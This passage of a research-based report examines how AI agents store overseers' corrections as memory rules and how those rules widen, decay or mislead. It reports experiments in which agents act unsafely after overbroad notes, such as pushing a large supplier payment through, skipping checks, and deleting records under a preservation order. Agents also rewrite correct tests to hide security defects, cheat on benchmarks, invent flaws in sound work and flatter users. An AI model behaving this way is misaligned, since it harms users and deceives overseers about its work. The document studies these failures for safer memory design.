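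The results suggest writing lessons from the original cases in one pass, grouped by type of task, rather than editing existing lessons. Anthropic's dreaming feature reads existing memory as well as past sessions, which resembles the conditions that did badly in the study, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it. A customer could check whether dreaming has the same problem by comparing how well agents do the same tasks with the reorganised memory and with the plain session records.

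Original cases are not always best, though. On tasks with everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with lessons written by one of the memory systems and 70% with the best-performing form of the original records. Records also pile up, so an organisation eventually has to select or condense them.

### A procedure reused for the opposite goal

Storing cases carries a different danger, because an agent may copy the actions from a task that looks like its own but requires the opposite actions. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of heating tin until it melts and cooling it until it solidifies. The two task descriptions share most of their words, so a similarity search can easily return the wrong case.

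Reusing a stored procedure caused a severe failure in Hermes, an open-source agent framework with its own memory. In simulated science tasks that involved finding a living thing, Hermes retrieved a detailed procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and carried it out. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved these tasks.

A step-by-step procedure like this falls between a case and a rule. It is specific enough to execute but no longer includes the circumstances that would show when not to use it. A vaguer lesson, such as "check the starting temperature first", does less harm when misapplied but is also less helpful. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the two kinds of memory.

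The paper's system, STRATA, is designed to keep the detailed procedures and prevent the mix-ups. It labels each procedure with its operation and object, so that "heat" and "cool" count as different even when the rest of the text matches. If no stored item is similar enough to the task, STRATA gives the agent nothing. It also links procedures with opposite operations. When it retrieves one, it adds the other with a warning not to confuse the two.

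Adding these links raised STRATA's score on the science tasks from 78.7 to 96.7, and its success rate on household chores from 89.5% to 98.6%. On web browsing, where opposite operations are rarer, the gain was only 1.8 points. The warnings work only if the model follows them, and Zhu and colleagues tested just one family of models, with only 23 science tasks.

It is less clear that the links would have prevented the Hermes failure. The repair was to STRATA, a different system, and its list of opposites has only two pairs: heat and cool, and create and delete. Neither obviously applies to finding a living thing. Someone adapting the idea to a fleet would need to list the opposites in their own work, such as "grant access" and "revoke access".

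### The gains from storing corrections

The case for keeping corrections is strong when they are right. *Learning on the Job*, a study by the company that makes the memory system it tests, tried an agent on 97 simulated customer-service tasks for a bank. The agent attempted each task four times and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, one version learned only whether it had succeeded, while another also received the correct sequence of actions if it had failed. Both wrote rules to a memory that they could search on later attempts.

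| Model | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

These success rates cover all four attempts, including the first, when the memory was still empty. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. With corrections it solved 22 of those at least once, and with verdicts alone it solved 5. But the agent with corrections was less consistent. After solving a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 88% for the agent with only verdicts.

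Mistral Large's success rate rose further, to 28.9%, when it read the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built.

In *Learning on the Job*, the benchmark supplied the feedback, so it was never wrong. The paper acknowledges that feedback in real use can be late, missing or mistaken, but does not address that problem. One of its design choices could make mistakes worse. The agent labels a rule based on a correction as verified and is instructed not to contradict or weaken it. If the agent's experience conflicts with the rule, it must save a separate note. This protects a good correction from an agent's misjudgement, but it would also stop the agent from revising a rule based on a bad correction.

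Each version ran only once. The agent faced the same tasks repeatedly, with some variation in how the simulated customer behaved, so the results apply best to work in which the same situations recur.

A broader test found smaller benefits. Ai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryBench*, combined 11 datasets covering general, academic and legal work. A language model played the user. For most tasks it had the reference answer or marking criteria, and criticised the system's responses in writing. The researchers stored these conversations and tested whether they helped with different questions. They compared plain retrieval, which searches the stored conversations directly, with three specialised memory systems called A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS. With the larger of two Qwen models, the average scores on a scale normalised for each dataset were:

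| | General | Academic | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored feedback | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.463 |
| Best plain retrieval | 0.705 | 0.738 | 0.495 |
| Best specialised system | 0.630 | 0.720 | 0.494 |

The best method in each row can differ between columns, so the table overstates how well both kinds of memory perform. Even so, the specialised systems do better than no stored feedback only on legal work, and they never do better than plain retrieval. Ai and colleagues suggest that these systems treat feedback as facts to remember rather than as information about how to do the work.

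The specialised systems again failed to outperform plain retrieval consistently when the feedback was noisier, consisting of clicks on "like", "dislike" and "copy". Such clicks are sparse, and in the simulation a user who rated an answer 1 out of 10 clicked "dislike" only about 15% of the time. Missing clicks are a milder kind of noise than confident but wrong corrections from an overseer.

Together, these experiments favour keeping the case as the permanent record and treating any rule as a summary that the organisation can discard and rewrite. The bank agents did gain a great deal from rules, but each rule came from a single case, began with the situation in which it applied, and repeated the important values exactly. Such rules keep much of what the case contains, and a person can read them in seconds.

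### Putting corrections into the weights

When a correction is trained into the model, no software has to retrieve it at the right moment. But the training risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989, after a small neural network that had learned to add one to other numbers lost that ability while learning to add two.

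It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose a tiny model with two weights, *a* and *b*, predicts a number from two inputs:

> prediction = *a* × *x* + *b* × *y*

A model computes *ax* + *by*, and both weights, *a* and *b*, are 1. The inputs *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 therefore give 2, which is correct. An overseer then says that *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 should give 0. Because *y* is 0 in this example, training on it can change only *a*, which falls to 0. This fixes the error, but the first pair of inputs now gives 1 instead of 2. Training on both examples would produce *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, which gives the right answer for each. Mixing old examples into the training data for this reason is called *rehearsal*.

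The decline that Zhang and colleagues measured has a different cause, since their models' weights never changed and the puzzles stayed the same. Because rehearsal is a remedy for forgetting in weights, a decaying text memory instead needs fewer rewrites and a store of the original cases.

An organisation that trains on corrections must also pay for training and retest the whole model after each update. These costs are easier to justify when feedback is plentiful. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was updating the model behind its code suggestions throughout the day, using data on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher. Cursor's model handled more than 400 million requests a day, so no single programmer's choices would have much influence on it.

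Collecting feedback from many users does not prevent every error. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it excessively agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited such behaviour.

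OpenAI had pooled ratings from a great many people, so individual slips would largely have cancelled out. The raters' liking for agreement would not have, because many of them shared it. If an organisation trained a model on one expert's corrections, both the expert's slips and biases would go into the weights, with no other ratings to offset them.

The problem did not show up clearly before release. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update in a limited test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release.

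OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. That was quick because the company still had the old model and had released the new one only three days before. If an organisation discovers a bad correction after months of updates, restoring the old model would also undo every good correction made since. To keep the good corrections, it would need to have stored the original cases so that it could remove the bad one and retrain.

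## Writing the rule without widening it

An overseer's correction can be right and still lead to a harmful rule if whoever writes the rule leaves out the circumstances in which the correction was right. An organisation that keeps the original cases can reword the rule later, but until then every agent follows the faulty version.

In an example from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete benchmark results from a project folder. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user replies, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent deletes the files and saves a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later simulated task, the user asks it to apply the month-end payment settings, which would send about $1.2 million of supplier payments to an unverified outside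 account. The agent applied the settings without comment in all ten runs with the note, but never applied them unchecked in ten runs without it.

### Widening at writing and widening at use

Liang and colleagues describe this failure with three sets of situations:

- `sc(H)` contains the situations in which the original conversation, or history *H*, justifies the behaviour.
- `sc(m)` contains the situations that the stored memory *m* covers as written.
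- `sc_π(m)` contains the situations in which the agent π acts on the memory.

In the example, `sc(H)` is one deletion, `sc(m)` is any action at all, and `sc_π(m)` includes a payment run.

A rule widens as it is written if `sc(m)` includes situations outside `sc(H)`. It widens in use if an agent applies it in a situation that neither the conversation nor the wording covers. A raw transcript of the conversation cannot widen in writing, so if an agent misapplies a transcript, it widened in use. An editor can repair the first kind of widening before any agent reads the rule. Better wording may reduce the second kind but cannot rule it out.

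A minimal example shows how much a missing condition can matter. Suppose that acting without asking is right in one context, *c*₀, and harmful in every other. One note records the action and the context, and a shorter one records only the action:

> full note = (act, *c*₀)
>
> short note = (act, any context)

An agent that does exactly what its note covers causes no harm with the full note. With the short note, it causes harm in every task outside *c*₀, so its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to the share of tasks outside that context. If clearing a user's own scratch files makes up 5% of its tasks, that rate is 95%. A fact-check or a filter for malicious content would not catch the problem, because the short note contains no false statement and nobody planted it.

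### Permission to skip a question

To measure the effect, Liang and colleagues had agents carry out 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused development token. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user dismissed the question with one of six phrasings. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

The researchers then gave each agent its note and a new task with much higher stakes. A model judge's median stakes rating was 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the new tasks. In 200 of these tasks, half from coding and half from everyday life, the agent could discover a reason to consult the user before acting. In another 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. The agents had instructions to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

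Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in under 1% of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the group of tasks. The user had only asked the agent to stop interrupting, but the agent also stopped running checks that would have interrupted nobody. In one case, Opus 4.7 applied storage rules without running an available test and deleted eleven years of simulated correspondence under a legal preservation order.

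Coding chores affected everyday tasks about as much as coding ones. These are the rates of unsafe action on the 100 everyday tasks in which the agent could consult the user:

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

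A transcript leaves nothing out, so the transcript column shows widening that happens when the memory is used. Three of the models acted unsafely much more often with the note than with the transcript, but the gap depends on the task. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either kind of memory when it had to carry out a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful. Liang and colleagues could not explain why transcripts are so risky on batch tasks.

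A remark about priorities had a similar effect in another version, where the user never waived confirmation and said only "you should prioritize speed here". Just 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the priority to that task. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 51% to 72% of runs. An overseer who says "here" is limiting the instruction to the current task, but that limit is lost if the note doesn't name the task.

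### Harsher criticism and weaker tests

A request for more care can also do harm when an agent turns it into a general rule. In a second experiment, users described a setback caused by lenient feedback, such as a failed exam, and complained of being reassured instead of corrected. About 92% of the agents' notes from these conversations contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work. The researchers then asked the agents to comment on 40 sound arguments. Without memory, no Claude model alleged a flaw in more than 4% of reviews. With the notes, Opus 4.8 alleged one in 46% of reviews, Fable 5 in 54%, Opus 4.7 in 61% and Sonnet 5 in 65%.

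Requests for kindness had the opposite effect. After a user asked for comfort, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of the errors in the user's mathematics, up from 22%.

The third experiment is the closest to how a software team would use a shared memory. Agents repaired outdated tests. The code was correct and the agents could not edit it, so changing the test was the right fix each time. After ten such repairs, the agents received 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was wrong. Each involved a safeguard, such as an access check or a rule for how long to keep records. The right response was to leave the failing test alone and report the bug.

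| Model | Hid the defect, no memory | Hid the defect, transcripts | Hid the defect, own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Most often, the agents rewrote the test to expect the faulty output. In one case, the code gave any unknown role an administrator's rights, and the edited tests asserted that an unknown role was allowed to delete things. If a programmer later fixed the code, those tests would fail and make the fix look like a mistake.

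The exact rates are uncertain because each comes from six sequences of repairs per model. Opus 4.8 hid 8% of defects after five repairs, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen.

The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by violating it. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, a larger increase than for the older Opus 4.7 or either Sonnet model.

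### Models that were less affected

Fable 5, the strongest Claude model in the study, largely avoided unsafe actions and rarely hid defects. The result on hidden defects is less clear than it looks, because a safety classifier ended 39% of the sessions that included notes, and the researchers counted those sessions as ones where the model did not hide the defect. Its cheating rate on ImpossibleBench rose only from 18% to 19% if every run that reached the message limit is counted as honest, but it rose from 22% to 34% among runs that finished. Fable 5 was also among the models that most often invented flaws in sound arguments. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model that handles one kind of overbroad rule well will handle others well.

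OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes. Only 15% of its notes about permission stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. Its notes still raised its rate of unsafe actions, and the share of defects it hid rose from 36% to 96%.

### The limits of reading the note

The obvious safeguard is to have someone read each note and reject the broad ones. To test how much widening can be detected from the text, Liang and colleagues had a model judge compare 599 notes with the instructions behind them. The judge used a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. It rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. Reading can therefore catch much of the widening when the notes are written.

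But the ratings did not reliably predict harm. Notes in the bottom three levels led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for notes at the top level. A reviewer who approved only the narrower notes would have prevented little harm. Organisations also need to test how agents given a rule behave on tasks outside its scope.

These experiments used one agent at a time, reading its own memory. Liang and colleagues list agents that share memory across users as future work, so applying the results to a fleet is an inference. It is reasonable in some respects, because the same agent in a new session and a different agent would both have only the note as a record of the original conversation. In a fleet, the note would also reach agents working for people who never waived anything, and Yang and colleagues' tests show that an agent can apply one user's convention to another.

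A fleet might do better in other respects. The researchers showed the agent the memory in every session, while a fleet's software would retrieve only items that seem relevant. A note about deleting files might never appear in a payment task, but a note about "taking actions" could match almost any task, and an instruction pinned for all agents would bypass the search. The researchers also designed the scenarios to expose the failure, so the rates do not show how often it occurs in ordinary work.

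### How a lesson loses its condition

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that wrote lessons only from their failed attempts at household, customer-service, shopping and web-browsing tasks. Three annotators compared a sample of the stored lessons with the original events. In about 20% to 35% of updates, depending on the model and task, they found that a lesson had lost a condition or was stated with more certainty than the evidence allowed.

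In one shopping task, the agent's instructions required it to click "Back to Search" before making a new search from a results page. The agent forgot and received an error. It then went through three steps:

1. It clicked the button, and the search page reappeared.
2. Its written reflection stated the requirement correctly, as something to do before a new search.
3. Its stored lesson applied "always" and required the agent to go back whenever it was on a results page.

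An agent that followed the stored lesson could never open a product from the results. The model that wrote the lesson had explained the mistake correctly and dropped the condition only when it turned that explanation into a rule. Asking a model to explain a correction does not guarantee that the condition will reach the memory, but copying the overseer's words into the record preserves it.

These agents had no overseer and did not know which attempts had failed. A person's correction gives the writer a better starting point, so the share of distorted lessons could be lower.

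Vague wording is not a substitute for saying when a rule applies, either. Zhang and colleagues found a lesson in one agent's memory that a lighter, fire source or oven "may be necessary" in tasks that change the state of a substance. Many such tasks require cooling, but the lesson does not distinguish melting from freezing, so the agent is just as likely to think of heat despite the cautious phrasing.

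Even when corrections lead to an approved result, a record of them may not help an agent with related tasks. In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) let an agent fail a task, repair its work with feedback until the result was accepted, and then attempt a related task with the record of the repair. In insurance and consulting workflows, agents with the full record completed 67 of 100 new tasks, compared with 42 for agents without it. In a second set of tasks from banking, law and consulting, the record did not help. Agents with it had 41 successes in one version and 45 in another, compared with 44 and 47 for agents without it.

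The difference seems to come from what the agent had learned. A common lesson in the first set was to open a ticket before acting and close it afterwards, which is right whatever the customer wants. In one task from the second set, the earlier work had used full-year discounting to value a business, and the memory described that method as approved by the user. The new request asked for mid-year discounting, but the agent calculated both versions and submitted the full-year one. Agents without the record got the task right. Zhang and Lin write that acceptance "validates a source outcome, not the scope of its reuse."

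Coding agents show similar habits. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) traces 115 failed coding attempts to something the agent had read in memory. The most common problem was that the agent applied a past solution to the wrong component or stage of the work.

### A form for the rule

These failures suggest storing each rule in separate fields, so that a writer cannot drop a condition without leaving a visible gap. The CodeRabbit correction about authentication code could look like this:

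| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Recommend returning early with a specific error code instead of nesting try-catch blocks |
| Conditions | The code is authentication middleware in this repository, and the team's monitoring tools track its errors |
| Exceptions | The programmer stated none |
| Reason | The team found nested blocks harder to debug in production, and its tools track specific codes more easily |
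| Overseer's words | The programmer's full reply, including the phrase "our auth middleware" |

The reason helps an agent, or a later editor, judge cases nobody foresaw. If the team replaces its monitoring tools, part of the reason no longer holds and someone should review the rule. The overseer's words let a reader check the other fields. If the overseer gave no reason or exception, the writer should record that, because an invented exception would look as authoritative as a real one.

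The user's reply about the benchmark files would not produce a rule, because it permitted only one deletion and that permission ended when the agent deleted the files. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a memory shared among several users and agents, in which the model that writes entries is explicitly told it may store nothing. An organisation could also keep permissions out of its shared memory and manage them through access controls. Liang and colleagues suggest that software should ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action, which would also protect against an agent applying a stored rule too broadly.

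### Testing the value of a condition

The best evidence for the conditions field comes from Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*. Their system corrects an agent's failed actions and stores the corrections that work. Suppose a request asks for people aged at least 18, and the agent's database query uses `age > 18`, which leaves out anyone who is exactly 18. The system tries `age >= 18` on the same data and confirms that the result improves. It then stores six things:

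- the situation, which is a query with a numeric threshold
- the original action
- the improved action
- the results of the check
- the condition for reuse, which is that the request includes the threshold itself
- a score for how well later uses turned out

A later request for people strictly above 18 looks almost the same, but applying the correction would give the wrong answer. Pu and colleagues built 60 pairs of tasks like this, in which the new task resembled the old one but did not meet the stored condition. Their agent succeeded on 49.8% of the new tasks, compared with 36.4% for an agent using ReasoningBank, a memory of general strategies without a conditions field. When their agent used a stored record, the record made the result worse 11.8% of the time, compared with 27.6% for ReasoningBank.

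The two systems differ in several ways, so the more useful test removed only the condition from Pu and colleagues' own records:

| Share of record uses that did harm | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Look-alike tasks | 11.8% | 34.2% |

Removing the condition nearly tripled the harm on look-alike tasks but made little difference on ordinary ones. An organisation that tests its rules only on ordinary tasks could easily conclude that conditions are not worth writing.

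The test is somewhat biased in favour of conditions, because the researchers kept a look-alike task only if the stored condition was false for it. The condition therefore always contained the information the agent needed, whereas a busy overseer may not think of the distinction that will matter next month. When the condition was present, software used it to filter records before the agent saw them, and the agent could read it in any record it received. The test removed both uses at once, so the results don't show which helped more. Filtering is safer where software can check the condition, as with a repository name or file type, because it doesn't depend on the model's compliance. None of these studies separately tested the fields for exceptions, reasons or the overseer's words.

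Pu and colleagues give useful instructions for writing a condition. The agent must be able to check the condition on a new task, and the condition must be capable of being false for a task that looks similar. "When reviewing code" fails the second requirement for a code reviewer because it is always true, while "When the code is authentication middleware in this repository" passes. Their software allows a record with no condition to be used anywhere, so the rule written with the least thought applies most broadly. A fleet operator could instead confine such a rule to the project it came from.

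### Who the rule is for, and for how long

A rule's task conditions do not determine whose work it should affect. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a user who rejects a travel itinerary. The lesson might apply to that session, that user, a group of similar users or everyone, and the rejection alone does not show which. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents misuse memories about their users, includes cases in which an agent applies one user's preference to other people or to a shared decision.

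*Who Remembers What?* handles this by recording who can read an entry separately from the situation the entry applies to. An entry may be open to everyone, to one user on all agents, to all users of one agent, or to one user on one agent. A lesson about one narrow task can therefore be open to everyone, because anyone might face that task, and a preference that covers everything one user does can be hidden from everyone else.

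Whoever writes the rule also has to decide how long it should apply. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for agents, classifies each correction as temporary, specific to a type of situation, or long-term before storing it. "Prioritize speed here" would be temporary. A model makes this classification, so it can go wrong in the same way as the rule's wording.

### The cost of rules that are too narrow

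A rule can also miss cases that it should cover. Take the earlier example in which the overseer was right about 1% of the hypothetical fleet's 6,000 daily tasks, and agents follow the rule 70% of the time:

| Rule as written | Tasks covered per day | Tasks improved | Tasks made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow, 0.25% of tasks | 15 | 10.5 | 0 |
| As the overseer meant it, 1% | 60 | 42 | 0 |
| Too broad, 4% | 240 | 42 | 126 |

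The broad rule improves 31.5 more tasks a day than the narrow one, but it also worsens 126 more. It is better only if a wrong application does less than a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good.

Researchers met this trade-off before shared agent memories were common. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They gave a small language model, Mistral 7B, 100 pieces of feedback like this, each meant for some situations and not others. They scored how far the model followed the feedback where it applied, ideally 1, and how much its behaviour changed where the feedback did not apply, ideally 0:

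| Method | Followed where it applied | Changed where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| C3PO, the researchers' training method | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Telling the model to think about relevance halved the unwanted changes but also cut the wanted ones by about 40%. C3PO did better on both counts, though the scores are mainly of historical interest because today's models are far more capable. The method used GPT-4 to write requests that the feedback covered and similar ones that it did not, then trained the model to change its answers only to the first group. The second group served the same purpose as Pu and colleagues' look-alike tasks.

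A lesson can be correct but too narrow to help much on new tasks. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that reviewers had verified, agents became somewhat better at the tasks the lessons came from. In four of five comparisons, however, they did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons, because the lessons remained tied to particular steps of the original task. Lessons from successful attempts helped more on new tasks than lessons from failures. An overseer who shows the agent what to do instead may therefore give it more to reuse than one who only points out the error.

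Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Transfer Learning* that general lessons transfer to new kinds of tasks better than records of specific commands. Coding agents using GPT-5 mini solved 52.3% of tasks without memory, 53.4% with records of commands from other kinds of coding work, and 56.0% with general insights from that work. The most useful insights concerned method, such as writing a quick test before submitting a change. The study's design favours general lessons because it excluded memories from the same set of tasks, where specific ones would have helped most. Some general lessons also did harm when agents followed a familiar routine that the new task did not allow.

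Designers disagree about how much detail to keep. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) instructs its model to store a rule only if it remains useful without the names, values and code of the original task. *Who Remembers What?* asks for the exact filename, option or error message. Each approach can be right for different content. An agent that applies "Test the change before submitting it" needlessly loses a few minutes, so a broad version of that rule is fairly safe. A filename or discounting method needs its original context.

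Rules that remove a check need the narrowest wording, because misapplying one can let a serious error through. Rules that add scrutiny are usually safer to share widely, but they can also cause problems, as with the agents that found fault with sound arguments.

When in doubt, an organisation should start with a narrow rule. A case the rule misses usually leads to another complaint about the same mistake, which shows where the rule should extend. An overbroad rule causes errors in work its author may never see. Starting narrow requires overseers to repeat themselves, however, and someone must decide how many repetitions justify a broader rule.

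## Deciding when one person's word is enough

The number of repetitions that justify a broader rule depends on how much harm the rule would do if it were wrong, and how much harm continues while the organisation waits. When a correction arrives, the organisation has four choices:

| Choice | Suits | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply it to the whole fleet at once | Urgent restrictions that are easy to lift | "Stop all payments to this account" | A mistaken ban blocks legitimate work |
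| Confine it to the person who gave it | Preferences and personal permissions | "Put the summary first in my reports" | Other agents repeat a mistake that one has unlearned |
| Wait for more evidence | Frequent, cheap mistakes that several people will notice | "Don't comment on the spacing in test files" | The mistakes continue in the meantime |
| Send it for approval | Rules that remove a check or affect irreversible actions | "Changes to the billing code no longer need a second reviewer" | The reviewer approves it without reading it |

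A language model can decide when one person's word is enough. In Li and colleagues' shared-memory benchmark, a model can admit each proposed fact, ask for better evidence, keep the fact private or abstain.

A fleet can confine a correction and still share other information. ShareMem, which Hu and colleagues tested with web-browsing agents, stores each user's preferences separately and shares only experience of how to do tasks. An agent can therefore learn how a travel site's filters work from another user's session, but choose a flight based on its own user's preferences. The software must sort the two kinds of information correctly, which is harder when an overseer combines them in one sentence.

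### Waiting for evidence with LiSA

In May 2026, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, proposed a precise way to decide when enough people have reported the same thing. LiSA works on a *guardrail*, a model that decides whether to allow or refuse what an agent is about to do. The guardrail's weights stay fixed, and it improves by reading rules that LiSA writes from users' reports:

1. Users report decisions that the guardrail got wrong, along with the right answer.
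2. At the end of each day, a language model turns the new reports into at most three broad rules, each of which recommends allowing or refusing something. One such rule allows people in confidential jobs to share information that is already public.
3. Software merges rules that have nearly the same meaning and adds up the reports for and against each one.
4. Software also looks for groups of similar cases in which some reports favour allowing and others refusing. For each group, it writes narrower *local rules* that describe how the two kinds of case differ. In one group, it was acceptable to mention that a friend had attended a public lecture, but not if the event belonged to a fringe group with radical beliefs.
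5. When a new case arrives, software retrieves the relevant rules. The guardrail sees any local rule that matches, but it sees a broad rule only if the rule's confidence score reaches a threshold. If no rule remains, the guardrail decides as it would have without a memory.

The confidence score estimates θ, the chance that the rule gives the right answer the next time the guardrail uses it. Before any reports arrive, LiSA treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *s* supporting reports and *c* contradicting ones, the likely values follow a Beta distribution, a curve that narrows as reports accumulate. LiSA takes a cautious value from the low end of the curve:

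> confidence = 5% quantile of Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*)

According to the model, there is only a 5% chance that θ is below this value. If no report contradicts the rule, the chance that θ is below some value *x* is *x* raised to the power *s* + 1. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives a formula that anyone can check on a calculator:

> confidence = 0.05^(1 / (*s* + 1))

| Supporting reports, none against | Confidence |
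|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.87 |

The default threshold is 0.55, so a rule with no contradictions needs five reports to meet it. With one contradiction it needs about seven supporting reports, and with five contradictions about 15. A simple success rate would give an uncontradicted rule 100% whether it had one report or twenty.

### Setting the threshold by the stakes

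LiSA allows separate thresholds for permissive and restrictive rules. Kim and colleagues did not show that separate thresholds help, because most rules that survived in their tests soon scored well above both. The option still makes sense for a fleet where wrongly permitting an action does more damage than wrongly refusing one.

An operator can derive a threshold from the benefit *B* of applying a correct rule and the harm *H* of applying a wrong one. Using a rule does more good than harm on average if θ × *B* is greater than (1 − θ) × *H*, which means that

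> θ > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If the operator uses the right-hand side as the threshold, the number of uncontradicted reports a rule needs rises quickly with the stakes:

| Harm of a wrong use, relative to the benefit of a right one | Threshold | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.55 | 5 |
| 4 times | 0.80 | 13 |
| 9 times | 0.90 | 28 |
| 19 times | 0.95 | 58 |

LiSA's default therefore suits decisions in which the two kinds of outcome matter about equally. Few organisations will receive 58 reports that the same safety check is unnecessary. Counting reports would usually mean never adopting a high-stakes rule, so somebody has to examine the rule itself.

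### Results with false reports

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of cases about privacy and harmful agent behaviour. In the main tests, the guardrail judged 50 or 60 cases a day for up to ten days, and received reports only on its mistakes. To imitate unreliable users, the researchers reversed the right answer in 10% or 20% of those reports. They compared LiSA with a version of ReasoningBank that writes broad rules and uses them immediately, and a version of Synapse that retrieves individual past cases. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong permissions and wrong refusals:

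| False reports | No memory | Synapse | ReasoningBank | LiSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.891 | 0.936 | 0.962 |
| 10% | 0.818 | 0.878 | 0.882 | 0.933 |
| 20% | 0.818 | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.917 |

ReasoningBank does better than Synapse when every report is true, but slightly worse when 20% are false. A false report stored as a case causes guardrail errors only on similar cases, whereas one that becomes a broad rule can affect many others. With 20% false reports, ReasoningBank keeps about a third of its improvement over having no memory, and LiSA keeps about two thirds of its own.

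The researchers then kept LiSA's rules and changed only how it decided which broad rules to show, again with 20% false reports:

| Test for showing a broad rule | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.854 |
| Share of reports that support the rule | 0.883 |
| 5% quantile of the Beta distribution | 0.917 |

Without a test, LiSA does no better than ReasoningBank. When all reports were true, removing the test lowered the average score only from 0.962 to 0.959, although results varied more between runs. An organisation that tries such a test on carefully checked feedback may therefore see little benefit.

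Two details of LiSA make it less cautious than the formula suggests. First, when the language model writes rules from a day's reports, each rule starts with the support of all that day's reports favouring the same answer, even those on other subjects. If users report six wrong refusals in one day and no wrong permissions, every permissive rule written that evening starts with six supporting reports and passes the default threshold at once. Second, local rules have no threshold. One true and one false report about similar cases are enough to create a pair of local rules, and the guardrail receives both, along with the number of reports for and against each. Someone adapting LiSA for a fleet should count only reports about the rule's own subject.

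### Twenty reports from one person

Kim and colleagues reversed each report independently, but they acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong. Such errors are the main problem when one overseer supplies all the reports, because someone who misunderstands a policy will give the same wrong correction each time it comes up.

Suppose an overseer has a 5% chance of being wrong about a policy and corrects agents on it five times. The chance that all five corrections are wrong is still 5%. If five overseers with the same error rate each correct agents once, judging independently, the chance that all five are wrong is about one in three million. LiSA's formula gives the resulting rule a confidence of 0.61 in both cases.

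Survey statisticians have a standard way to discount answers that tend to agree for reasons other than being right. If *n* reports have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as this many independent reports:

> effective reports = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Putting that number into LiSA's formula gives a rough idea of what 20 uncontradicted reports are worth:

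| Correlation between reports | Effective reports | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 |

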